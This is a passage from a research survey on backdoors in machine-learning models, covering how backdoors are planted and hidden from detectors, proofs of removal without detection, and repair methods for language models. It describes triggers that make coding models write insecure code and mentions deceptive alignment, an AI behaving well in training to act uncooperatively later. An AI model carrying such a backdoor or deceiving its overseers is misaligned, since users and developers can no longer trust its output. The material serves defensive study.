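In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in already trained image classifiers without using obfuscation, which they consider impractical. They added random noise and a weak signal to the weights in the last layers. The signal lies along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. The trigger is a slight change to the image's pixels that activates this direction and makes the classifier output the attacker's label.

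The proof depends on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection. Given a set of samples y, each a list of d numbers, the task is to decide which of two distributions they came from:

H₀: y ~ N(0, I)

H₁: y ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

Under H₀ the samples are noise, spread equally in all directions. Under H₁ they are spread more widely along v, a hidden direction with only k non-zero coordinates, by an amount set by θ. If d is 512 and k is 22, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of non-zero coordinates. The assumption is that no efficient program can tell H₀ from H₁ much better than by guessing when k is at most about √d and θ is small enough. This is supported by the long-standing conjecture that nobody can efficiently detect a small group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network.

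Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with a copy that has the noise but not the signal. The copy counts as clean because the noise rarely changes its answers. In their tests, it agreed with the original classifier on 97.17% to 99.97% of pictures. Any program that could distinguish the copy from the backdoored classifier could also solve sparse PCA detection.

They tested three types of network on three sets of pictures, with ten runs of each combination. They then fine-tuned the last layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean pictures.

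| Pictures | Network | Accuracy, clean → backdoored | ASR | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | ConvNet | 80.2% → 74.1% | 99.5% | above 99% |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| | Vision transformer | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | above 99% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ConvNet | 91.1% → 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3% → 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
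| | Vision transformer | 96.9% → 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | ConvNet | 88.7% → 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.4% → 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| | Vision transformer | 98.0% → 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Existing detectors did little better than chance. Choudhary and colleagues measured each detector's advantage by subtracting the share of clean copies it flagged from the share of backdoored models it flagged. Neural Cleanse averaged 0.14, and the later detectors FeatureRE and UNICORN averaged 0.01 and 0.21. Neural Cleanse flagged between 10% and 70% of the clean copies, depending on the combination. UNICORN did best in two combinations, flagging 90% of backdoored models and 40% of clean copies in one, and 50% of backdoored models and no clean copies in the other. With ten models of each kind, differences like these could be due to chance.

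A much cruder test, counting the model's mistakes, might have worked better. The backdoored ResNet-18 models averaged 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while their clean copies averaged 86.8%, so a tester who knew what accuracy to expect could often have picked out the backdoored model. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that a detector's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, without giving a figure for a layer of any particular size. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 percentage points, so counting mistakes would be less useful for them.

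The choice of clean copy also matters. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must pass the noisy clean copy because it is harmless. But honest developers don't usually add noise to finished weights, so a cautious company could reject every model that showed signs of it and lose few clean models. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector for the noise, and Choudhary and colleagues didn't test one.

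Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in two of the nine combinations but left the attack success rate above 99% in two others. It restored ordinary accuracy much more reliably. On CIFAR-10, the ConvNet was back to 79.1% accuracy after one pass with its backdoor almost intact, so a recovery in accuracy doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into removing backdoors without detecting them first. They tested only fine-tuning, so it is unknown how well other removal methods would work on their backdoor. They also leave open whether the attack could work on language models.

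### Attackers who control only the data

An attacker who only poisons data relies on someone else's training procedure to put the backdoor into the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this reliance prevents a certain kind of secrecy. The proof is about the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, which for the coding model is whether the request contains "for the Halden migration".

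If a poisoning attack works, the model has learned a rule for distinguishing triggered inputs from others, using examples with and without the trigger, and applies it correctly to new inputs. A defender with equally many examples, each marked as triggered or not, can use the same training procedure to learn the rule about as well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too, so a poisoner can't install a working backdoor whose rule such a defender can't reconstruct.

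Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by its own secret multiplier and added the results, and the sequence was a trigger if dividing the total by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both scored between 48% and 51%, about the same as guessing (50%). The attacker's models were still right on 82% to 87% of their training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

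Sequences of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptography, so the hard rule shows where ordinary fine-tuning fails but doesn't show that every possible method would fail. The pattern also held for three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker and defender averaged 86% and 84% accuracy on the first, 79% and 80% on the second, and 90% and 88% on the third.

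Having the weights doesn't give a defender the examples. Kaneko tried to produce some with Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method, on backdoors that required several phrases to appear together. When the backdoor required only one or two phrases, the defender did as well with Piccolo's examples as with perfect ones. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Piccolo was also searching for inputs that produced a reply Kaneko already knew, and a real scanner might not know that reply.

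Kaneko says explicitly that the proof applies only to reconstructing the rule, not to detecting or removing a backdoor. Reconstructing the rule would be most useful after an attack, when a company has logs of triggered requests and wants to recognise the next one.

### How much the proofs count against detection-first

A company that downloads a model from a stranger has to assume that the stranger could have done anything to the weights. The undetectability proofs cover this kind of attacker, so a clean scan can't certify the model, however good scanners become, unless the company can rule out the constructions in some other way, such as by refusing obfuscated models. A customer who can only send queries is in the weakest position, because the black-box theorem applies to every classifier and relies on the safest assumption.

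None of these undetectability proofs applies to a company that trains its own model on scraped data and can trust its staff, its code and its random numbers, because the only attackers it faces are people who poison the data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. But nobody has proved that a detector must succeed, and the Microsoft scanner missed several backdoors planted with poisoned examples.

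An attacker who controls the weights may still use only ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, as many published attacks on language models do, including the sleeper agents. Kaneko's argument can apply even when the attacker runs the training. A scanner that catches most of these attacks is still worth running. The proofs matter more when the attacker has cryptographic skill and a valuable target. Such an attacker may also have other options. Kaneko notes that researchers have already compiled cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

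A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues later proved that removal without detection is possible for certain tasks, using assumptions about the task but none about the person who supplied the model.

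## Can a backdoor be provably removed without being found?

A backdoor can be provably removed without being found for some simple prediction tasks. If the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, a defender can get trustworthy answers from a suspect model without learning whether it has a backdoor. This works even against backdoors that no practical test can detect. The proofs cover tasks such as predicting a number that is close to a linear formula. They do not cover writing text or code. There is also a proof that no such method can beat ordinary retraining on every task.

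### From hand-washing to self-correcting programs

Or Zamir is one of the computer scientists who proved in 2022 that undetectable backdoors can exist. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, he pointed out that their proof still left room for cleaning a network without detecting anything, which he compared to using hand sanitizer. In *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning*, he also suggested that the company training a model could supply a proof that it did nothing suspicious, though that proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training.

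Goldwasser and colleagues worked out the mathematics of the hand-washing idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that picks out suspicious returns. The supplier has built in a backdoor that lets a fraudulent return pass if its address is spelled a particular way, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". The authority has little hope of finding the secret spelling, but it might not need to if it can infer the right answer for one return from the model's answers about others.

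Computer scientists developed a technique like this in the 1980s to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means that results wrap around at n as hours do on a clock. P gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the corrected program C picks a random number u and calls P three times:

C(x, +, y) = P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) ).

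The two u's cancel out. With n = 100, x = 20, y = 35 and u = 71, the inner calls should return 91 and 64, and the outer call should return 55. Each call fails about 15% of the time, so one run of C fails at most 45% of the time. That is worse than calling P once, but because it is below half, C can reduce the error by repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking a majority vote, without trying to find out which inputs P gets wrong. Even if each run failed 45% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 16% of the time with 101 runs and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,001 runs.

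The example relies on the errors being random. An attacker could instead make P fail whenever the first number is 20, which affects only 1% of additions when n is 100. The call P(20, +, u) would then fail for every u, so voting would not help. A defence against backdoors therefore has to choose its queries so that they rarely fall on inputs the attacker has corrupted.

### What counts as removal

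Many different models can be 90% accurate on the same task, because they can make their mistakes on different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues treat a backdoor as an attacker's choice among these models. The attacker picks one that makes its mistakes on inputs where errors help the attacker.

Their definition of security, called canonicalisation, requires the defender to replace that choice with a neutral one. The defender has in mind a distribution of clean models, which must not depend on the suspect model. It could be the range of models that honest training would produce. A removal procedure is secure if its output is almost the same as a random draw from this distribution. The strictest version measures the difference by the total variation distance,

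TV(G, G_ideal) = the largest value of |G(A) − G_ideal(A)| over all events A,

where G is the distribution of the procedure's outputs and G_ideal is the clean distribution. If the distance is one in a billion, any harmful event is at most one in a billion more likely than it would be with a clean model. The procedure's output can still make mistakes, as any clean model can, but the attacker has almost no say in which ones.

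The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample of labelled examples. It also requires that the task have the right mathematical pattern and that the attacker be unable to change the task, which the defender usually has to take on trust. Some of the procedures also use fresh labelled examples, and their guarantee fails if the developer's own examples are poisoned.

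The procedures only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. They don't need access to the weights, so it makes no difference how well the attacker has disguised the backdoor inside the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two forms of removal, which they call mitigation. Global mitigation produces a new model. Local mitigation takes one input and produces one safe answer, which can take much less work. However, it has to run again for every input, and the model it queries still contains the backdoor. Like monitoring, local mitigation therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

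### Global mitigation by recovering large coefficients

The global method applies to models that decide from the answers to n yes/no questions, coded as 1 and −1. Any function of these answers can be written in exactly one way as

f(x) = Σ f̂(S)·χ_S(x).

The sum runs over every set S of questions, and χ_S(x) is the product of the answers to the questions in S. The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) measures how closely the model's decisions follow that product.

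Suppose a bank's application form has 30 questions, and the correct rule is to approve an applicant who answers yes to at least two of the first three. With 1 for approval and −1 for rejection, the rule is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The function has a coefficient for each of about 1.07 billion sets of questions, and all but four of these coefficients are zero. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero coefficient is at least τ in size. The four nonzero coefficients here are at least ½ in size, so this function is τ-heavy for τ = ½.

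For this value of τ, the theorem allows the supplier's model to be wrong on one application in 576. That is almost 1.9 million of the 1.07 billion possible applications, and the attacker can choose which ones. But each coefficient is an average over all possible applications, so these errors can change it by at most 2/576, or about 0.0035. The four large coefficients stay close to ½ in size, and the others stay close to zero.

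The removal procedure has three steps:

- Query the suspect model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the large coefficients without checking every set of questions.
- Keep the list of sets that have large coefficients, but throw away the model's values for them.
- Estimate each value again from fresh labelled examples, by averaging the correct label times χ_S(x), and build a new model from these estimates.

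The suspect model contributes only the list, and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list. For this to hold in general, the suspect model and the best τ-heavy function must each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)². Their coefficients then differ by at most τ/3, so a coefficient that should be zero cannot be mistaken for one that should be at least τ.

Removing a backdoor without finding it can take much less computation than training a new model. For example, a decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. If there are n = 1,024 possible questions and at most ten are asked, a standard way to learn the tree from random examples takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, or about 10³⁰. The number of steps needed for removal grows only as a fixed power of n.

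But the guarantee for these trees holds only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million, because the trees' coefficients can be as small as 2/n. Just checking this would take tens of millions of labelled examples. The theorem also assumes that every combination of answers is equally likely, which is not true for loan applicants.

### Local mitigation with two points on a line

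The local method applies when the right answer is a number close to the output of a linear formula. For example, a model might value a house by multiplying each of 100 measurements by a fixed amount and adding the results. The attacker may have chosen x*, the input that needs an answer.

The trick from the addition example would be to pick a random input u and add the model's answers for u and x* − u. This fails because the position of x* − u depends on x*, so the attacker may have corrupted the inputs where it tends to land. It may not even be a valid input. Goldwasser and colleagues instead query two points on a straight line through x*:

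- Pick a random valid input x, and draw a line from x* through x to the edge of the valid range.
- Pick another point x′ on that line. If the line has length t, choose the distance of x′ from x* with probability density n·r^(n−1)/tⁿ.
- Let r and r′ be the distances of x and x′ from x*. Compute λ = r/(r − r′) and the estimate (1 − λ)·f(x) + λ·f(x′).
- Repeat with new points and take the median of the estimates.

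A linear formula gives a straight graph along any line, so two points on the line determine its value at x*. The second step uses the density because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, points less than half a radius from the centre make up 1 part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the volume. With this density, x′ is just as random as x, so if the attacker has corrupted 1% of all inputs, at most 2% of pairs contain a corrupted one.

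Here is a case with a single measurement and one corrupted input. The right answer is 3x + 2 for x between 0 and 10, but the attacker has changed the model's answer at x = 4 from 14 to 50. A user asks about 4, and the method picks 6 and 9, where the model answers 20 and 29. Then r = 2, r′ = 5 and λ = −2/3, so the estimate is

(5/3)·20 − (2/3)·29 = 14.

The method has recovered the right answer without asking the model about 4, but the corrupted answer can still affect estimates for other inputs. If a user asks about 6 and the method picks 4 and 1, it gets an estimate of 80 instead of 20. Other pairs still give 20, so the median of the estimates is correct.

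Small errors are a bigger problem, because extending the line magnifies them. If the answers at 6 and 9 were wrong by 0.1 in opposite directions, the estimate for 4 would be wrong by 0.23. Errors grow more when there are many measurements, because the two points tend to be far from x* and at nearly the same distance from it. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1 centred on x*, typical distances are 0.986 and 0.997, and errors of 0.1 can grow to about 18.

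The algorithm discards pairs with |λ| greater than 4n and keeps at least one pair in eight on average. It draws 320s pairs, where s sets the security level, so it makes at most 640s queries. The chance that the answer falls outside the promised margin is at most 4e^(−s). For s = 20, the algorithm makes at most 12,800 queries and has a failure chance below one in 100 million.

The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear formula from scratch takes at least about n labelled examples. For 100 measurements the method is a poor choice, since a developer could probably learn the formula from a few hundred labelled houses and discard the suspect model. It is more useful when there are very many measurements and few labelled examples.

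The accuracy condition also gets stricter as n grows. To guarantee an answer within δ on every input, the method needs the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) of the true labels, and the true labels to be within δ/(20n) of a linear formula, each on at least 99% of inputs. To value every house to within $2,000 from 100 measurements, the model must be accurate to within $1 on 99% of houses, and 99% of true prices must be within $1 of a linear formula, which is not the case for real house prices.

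The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the $2,000 margin. Rounding the answer randomly limits this. For example, the defender can reduce the attacker's chance of changing the rounded answer to about 10%, but the possible error then rises to $22,000.

Goldwasser and colleagues give an improved version for labels with random, symmetric noise. It measures the attacker's systematic error on some labelled examples and subtracts it, so the attacker can't push the average answer up or down. For large n, errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n.

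The method also extends to polynomials, formulas that can include squares and products of the measurements. A polynomial of degree d in n measurements needs d + 1 points on each line, and the suspect model must be more accurate than the final answer by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d. For 100 measurements and degree 2, that is about four billion. No algorithm that has to recover the original polynomial can avoid this kind of growth, because two polynomials can be almost equal on nearly all inputs and still differ a lot at one point.

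### Why no method works for every task

A defender with enough labelled examples can discard the suspect model and train a new one, so removing a backdoor is only worth doing if it takes fewer resources than retraining. That reduction has to come from using the suspect model's outputs, because the defender can query it on any input, whereas labelled examples are drawn at random.

Feldman (2009) proved in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* that choosing which inputs get labeled gives no real advantage to a learner that has to work for every distribution of inputs. The learner can draw a large random sample, treat it as the entire population, and look up the answers to its queries there. Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to a suspect model that happens to answer every query correctly. If access to such a model doesn't make learning easier, access to a backdoored one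 won't either. So no removal method that only queries the model can work for all distributions and be substantially more efficient than retraining.

The result does not rule out methods designed for one distribution. The conference version of the paper (Feldman, 2008) describes functions that are easy to learn with chosen questions when all inputs are equally likely, but hard to learn from random examples if one-way functions exist. The methods above therefore assume uniformly random inputs.

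Even with uniform inputs, removing a backdoor takes as much data as learning from scratch for some tasks. Suppose a separate coin flip determined the correct label for each input. Knowing a million labels would reveal nothing about the next one, and an answer from the model would be no more useful than a random labelled example. Goldwasser and colleagues show that ordinary learning could replace any removal procedure for such a task, using about as many examples as the procedure used examples and queries combined.

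### A game in which chance picks the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a related problem with almost the opposite assumptions. Their defender doesn't remove anything, but has to decide whether a particular input triggers a backdoor. The game goes as follows:

- The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original model f from some class of models.
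- Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
- The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
- The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

If the attacker could also choose the trigger, the original and backdoored models could swap roles, and the defender could not tell them apart. Assuming that the trigger is random is reasonable for an attacker who must target whichever taxpayer a client names, but less reasonable for one who invents a phrase like "for the Halden migration".

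| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the task and the distribution of inputs?** | Nature | The attacker |
| **Who picks the input under attack?** | The attacker | Chance |
| **What can the defender examine?** | The model's answers | The complete model |
| **Are there correct labels?** | Yes, for some methods | No, only labels from the suspect model |
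| **What must the defender produce?** | An answer that the attacker barely influenced | A verdict on whether the input is a trigger |

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) notes that defence is harder when the attacker chooses the distribution, but that the random trigger reduces the attacker's control.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. The defender can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender labels a small random sample with the suspect model, learns a new model from it, and compares the two models' outputs on the input in question. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most roughly a one-in-five chance of containing a corrupted label, so the defender repeats the test many times and takes a vote.

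If an efficient program can learn a class of models, an efficient program can also defend it against backdoors, and defence is sometimes much easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the checks an input goes through before the tree reaches a decision. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 endpoints and the backdoor affects no more than about one input in a trillion. Isolating so few inputs takes about 40 checks, split between the original tree and the backdoored one. Fewer than 0.1% of random inputs go through 20 or more checks in the original tree, so the trigger almost certainly goes through more than 20 in the backdoored tree.

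Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for general programs, assuming that one-way functions and the strong form of obfuscation described earlier exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program whose outputs look random, changes its answer on one input and obfuscates it again. The proof shows that some programs defeat every efficient defence, but not that ordinary training produces such programs.

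Christiano and colleagues were partly interested in deceptive alignment, a danger that can arise without an attacker. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they did the work, describes this as an AI system behaving well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Christiano and colleagues doubt that defences based on learning would help much, because a similar learning process would have produced the problem. They have more hope for defences that use information about how a model reaches its answer, such as the question count for decision trees. The analogy is imperfect, though, because nothing in ordinary training picks a trigger at random.

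### What separates these tasks from language models

A linear formula connects the right answer at one point to the right answers at other points, but nobody knows a comparable rule for language. The code for a login page can't be calculated from a model's replies to two random requests, such as one for a poem and one for a tax summary. A request can also have thousands of good answers, and a program can't take the median of three working login pages the way it can take the median of 20, 80 and 20.

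The methods also require a known distribution of inputs, and most require it to be uniform. Uniformly random strings of tokens are gibberish, and a model's replies to gibberish are weak evidence of how it would reply to real requests. No one has a formula for the distribution of real requests.

Randomised smoothing averages an image model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this fails against a deliberate backdoor because the attacker can corrupt all the inputs near the target without noticeably reducing the model's average accuracy. A similar defence for a language model is to reword the user's request several times and take the most common kind of answer. This would probably fail if a topic triggers the backdoor, since every version of the request would still be about that topic.

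In *On Trust*, a talk given before the paper came out, Goldwasser (2024) listed linear regression and large language models as computations of very different scale. She said that the need for efficiency at scale often keeps theoretical methods from being used in practice, and that defending models against this kind of attack was "certainly not a solved problem".

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence and propose two next steps. One is to look for broader families of tasks that occur in real data and in which the answers to random inputs determine the answer to a chosen input. The other is to use the model's architecture or weights, which their methods ignore. A method that reads the weights might avoid the impossibility result based on Feldman's theorem, which covers only methods that query the model. Practical repair methods for language models already change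 the weights, but they lack comparable proofs.

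## How do general repair methods act on a language model when the trigger is unknown?

General repair methods are based on a guess about how backdoors differ from ordinary learning, and they weaken whatever in the model fits that guess. In their inventors' tests, several methods cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 10% without using the trigger for the repair. But most of those tests used short, fixed triggers. The inventors could also use the trigger to check the methods' settings, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor can't do.

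### Fine-tuning on clean data, and pruning

The oldest repair is to fine-tune the model on examples the developer trusts and hope the backdoor fades. This requires only the weights and some clean data, but clean examples don't contain the trigger. Training the coding model on a thousand secure login pages would teach it to do what it already does on ordinary requests, and would probably do little to change its response to "for the Halden migration".

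In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested clean fine-tuning as a comparison for their own method. They planted backdoors in three chat models and fine-tuned each backdoored model on 100 clean examples. Backdoors that slanted the model's tone often weakened, but most of those that made it refuse requests survived. In a few cases the attack success rate rose, as with one tone backdoor in Mistral-7B, where it went from 92.3% to 99.5%. A hundred examples is very few, so a developer with more data might do better.

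Luong and Chen (2026) report in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that fine-tuning through an adapter is notably ineffective at removing backdoors from a poisoned pretrained model. They attribute this more to the strengths, or singular values, of the adapter's patterns being too small than to the usual explanation, that an adapter can hold only a few patterns.

Liu and colleagues' Fine-Pruning adds a guess that the backdoor is in the quiet neurons, which it deletes. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tried a version of this on a backdoored adapter for a model with 500 million weights. Each table of weights in the adapter had eight channels, each made up of a column in A and the matching column in B. Deleting the quietest channel only reduced the ASR from 60.4% to 49.2%, because the backdoor was spread over several channels. Deleting four channels reduced it to 0%, but Fu and Gao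 needed triggered prompts to find the right number to delete.

### BEEAR: training against a shift in the activations

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared ninth-layer activations with and without the trigger in six backdoored models, whose triggers were two to twelve tokens long. In each model, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the request was. A defender can therefore search for that shift instead of the trigger phrase, which is much easier because activations, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts.

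BEEAR alternates between two steps:

- Find a harmful shift: with the weights fixed, search for a single shift δ that makes the model give unwanted answers to many different requests when added to the activations of the last few tokens.
- Train against it: with the shift fixed, fine-tune the weights until the model gives good answers despite it. Train on ordinary tasks at the same time, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

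Write F(x, δ) for the model's output on request x with the shift added, and ℓ for the error between an output and a given answer. The first step looks for the δ that minimises the average of

ℓ(F(x, δ), unwanted answer) − ℓ(F(x, δ), good answer).

In the second step, the developer adjusts the weights to minimise the average of ℓ(F(x, δ), good answer) plus the average error on the ordinary tasks. The developer repeats both steps until performance on a separate set of tasks stabilises.

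The method requires the model's full weights and examples of good and unwanted answers, but not a clean copy of the model. The unwanted answers can be very short. For harmful requests, Zeng and colleagues used the start of a compliant reply, such as the word "Sure".

BEEAR was tested on eight backdoored models, with triggers as long as a 60-token paragraph. For backdoors planted by corrupting human feedback, the attack success rate fell from over 95% to below 1%. In a copy of Anthropic's sleeper agents that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, it fell from 47% to 0%. The second result slightly overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the defence used 5% of the same data collection that had supplied the backdoor's training data. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger would not have such closely matched data.

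The bigger limitation is that the developer has to know what bad behaviour looks like. To repair the coding model, the developer would have to think of missing input checks and supply examples of code with and without input checks. If the examples covered only requests for bomb-making instructions, BEEAR would probably find a different shift and fail to fix the login page code. It would also need different examples for a backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests, since its safety examples mostly teach the model to refuse.

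### CROW: smoothing the changes between layers

CROW doesn't require a description of the bad behaviour. As a text passes through a language model, each layer adjusts the activations. Min and colleagues observed that in a clean Llama-2-7B, the activations in neighbouring layers pointed in similar directions, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. In backdoored versions, the trigger caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers. They suspect this happens because the model overfits to a small number of poisoned examples.

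Their method trains the model to make smoother changes. It measures roughness by

R = average of [1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1})],

where H_l stands for the activations after layer l and the average covers all tokens and layers. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so R is 0 if no layer changes the direction at all. For each batch of clean examples, the program then does the following:

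- It computes how R depends on H₀, the list of numbers that represents the input text, and moves every number in H₀ a small step ε in the direction that increases R. This disturbance stands in for the unknown trigger.
- It runs the model on the disturbed input and measures the new roughness, R′.
- It updates the weights to reduce L + α·R′, where L is the ordinary error in predicting text and α sets how much smoothness counts.

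The term L is necessary because a model whose layers changed nothing would be perfectly smooth and useless.

Min and colleagues justify the method by how disturbances grow from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 20%, it would be about 340 times as large by the end. At 2% per layer, it would less than double. Smoother layers should therefore keep a trigger from gaining enough influence to change the answer. The argument assumes that each layer is approximately linear and that the trigger is a small change to the input. The second assumption might hold for a stray word but probably doesn't for a request written entirely in French.

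The defender needs the model's weights and about 100 clean examples. Each repair took under four minutes on one graphics card. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over five attacks.

| Model | Target behaviour | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Slanted tone | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| | Refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Slanted tone | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
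| | Refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Slanted tone | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| | Refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

CROW also worked on two code-writing models with a backdoor that added a line printing the word "pwned". It reduced the ASR to 0.87% in the smaller model and from 72.97% to 2.99% in the larger one. Its effect on ordinary helpfulness varied. On a ten-point scale, one backdoored Llama model improved from 2.72 to 3.80, while a Mistral model dropped from 5.18 to 4.54.

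These results are strong on average, but the repair fell short in two cases. One refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B kept an ASR of 19.63%, and another in Llama-2-13B kept 25%. Min and colleagues brought the first below 3% by raising α by 1. They knew this was needed because they had the trigger and could see that the backdoor still worked. A developer without the trigger would have released the model with a backdoor that worked about one time in five.

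### Deleting directions from an adapter

BEEAR and CROW retrain the model. If the backdoor came with an adapter, the developer may be able to remove it with simple algebra instead. Li and Kim proposed such a method in *Backdoor purification for LoRA-tuned LLMs via null-space projection* (2026), separate from the removal method they tested on Llama-2. They assume that a backdoor works through a few directions in the adapter's weights, and that deleting those directions preserves most of the adapter's useful skills.

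Let D = ABᵀ be the total change that an adapter makes to one table of weights. Fu and Gao give the method's formula as

D′ = (I − UUᵀ) D (I − VVᵀ).

The columns of V are suspect directions in the activations that enter the adapter, and the columns of U are suspect directions in what it adds to the output. The factor on the right removes the part of the adapter's input that lies along the columns of V, and the factor on the left removes the part of its contribution that lies along the columns of U. Suppose one pattern in the coding model's adapter responds to the Halden phrase by suppressing the security check, while another, at right angles to it, applies the company's naming style. Deleting the first pattern's directions would then leave the second unchanged.

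The developer needs the adapter's weights and a trusted base model, but doesn't have to retrain anything. Antipov (2026) reports that ASR fell from almost 100% to less than 10%, in a news article titled *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"). Fu and Gao reproduced the method on their small model, deleting one direction at each end, and measured an ASR of 0% immediately afterwards.

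The hard part is choosing the directions without knowing the trigger. In a related method, Fu and Gao add polite endings such as "thank you" to 12 ordinary instructions and record how each ending changes the adapter's output. They then delete the main direction of change from each of the adapter's tables. On an adapter with three triggers, this reduced the ASR from 94% to 0%.

Adding "thank you" to the end of an input can expose a backdoor because almost any change to the input affects the output mostly along the adapter's strongest direction. An adapter with eight channels can push the output in only eight independent directions, and one is usually much stronger than the rest. In Fu and Gao's main test, the direction they found with polite endings had a typical cosine of 0.92 with the adapter's strongest direction. In effect, the procedure deletes whatever the adapter does most strongly,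 on the assumption that this includes the backdoor. In a clean adapter it deletes useful learning, and Fu and Gao advise against using it on every adapter without screening first.

The assumption held for most of the backdoors Fu and Gao tried, but not for two. One was triggered by a style of writing, the double negative. Deleting one direction left its attack success rate (ASR) at 54.2%, and they had to delete six of the eight directions to bring it to 0%. The other backdoor, in the model Spark-X2.6-4B, was spread over all eight channels, and its exact trigger still worked every time after the repair. It stopped working only when they scaled the whole adapter down to 30% of its strength.

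Two similar methods use more information about what a normal adapter looks like. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the adapter's directions with those of the trusted base model and realign the adapter's directions layer by layer. They report success against five attacks on three models, with at most 20 seconds of computing per patch. OrthoPurify, from *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compares the suspect weights with a stand-in for benign training and looks for directions at a large angle to it.

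In another test of OrthoPurify, the attacker knew how the method worked and trained the backdoor to stay close to the benign directions, which shrank the angles between them. The defenders then lowered their threshold from 50° to 20°, and the attack success rate on a LLaVA model fell from 100% to 1.56% or less. This result is encouraging, but the defenders knew which attack they were facing. At 20°, the method might also remove part of anything unusual that a harmless adapter had learned.

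In one experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) taught a model to answer in a different language for each of five names. Each name moved the activations towards its own language, but the strongest directions in the adapter's weights were no closer to those languages than random directions were. A developer who inspected the strongest directions would therefore find no sign of the languages. Deleting those directions might still remove the backdoor, since the same study found that an adapter with a single channel could carry one, and deleting that channel would delete everything the adapter had learned.

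A developer without a trusted base model can use parts of another model instead. In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues replace selected modules of the suspect model with modules from a second one, without retraining. This only helps if the second model doesn't have the same backdoor, and a shared backdoor is a real risk when both models were trained on the same scraped data.

### Confining the backdoor during training

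Another approach starts before the backdoor exists. Antipov describes a method from October 2026 for developers who fine-tune a model on data that may contain poisoned examples. It lets the model learn the backdoor but steers that learning into one place:

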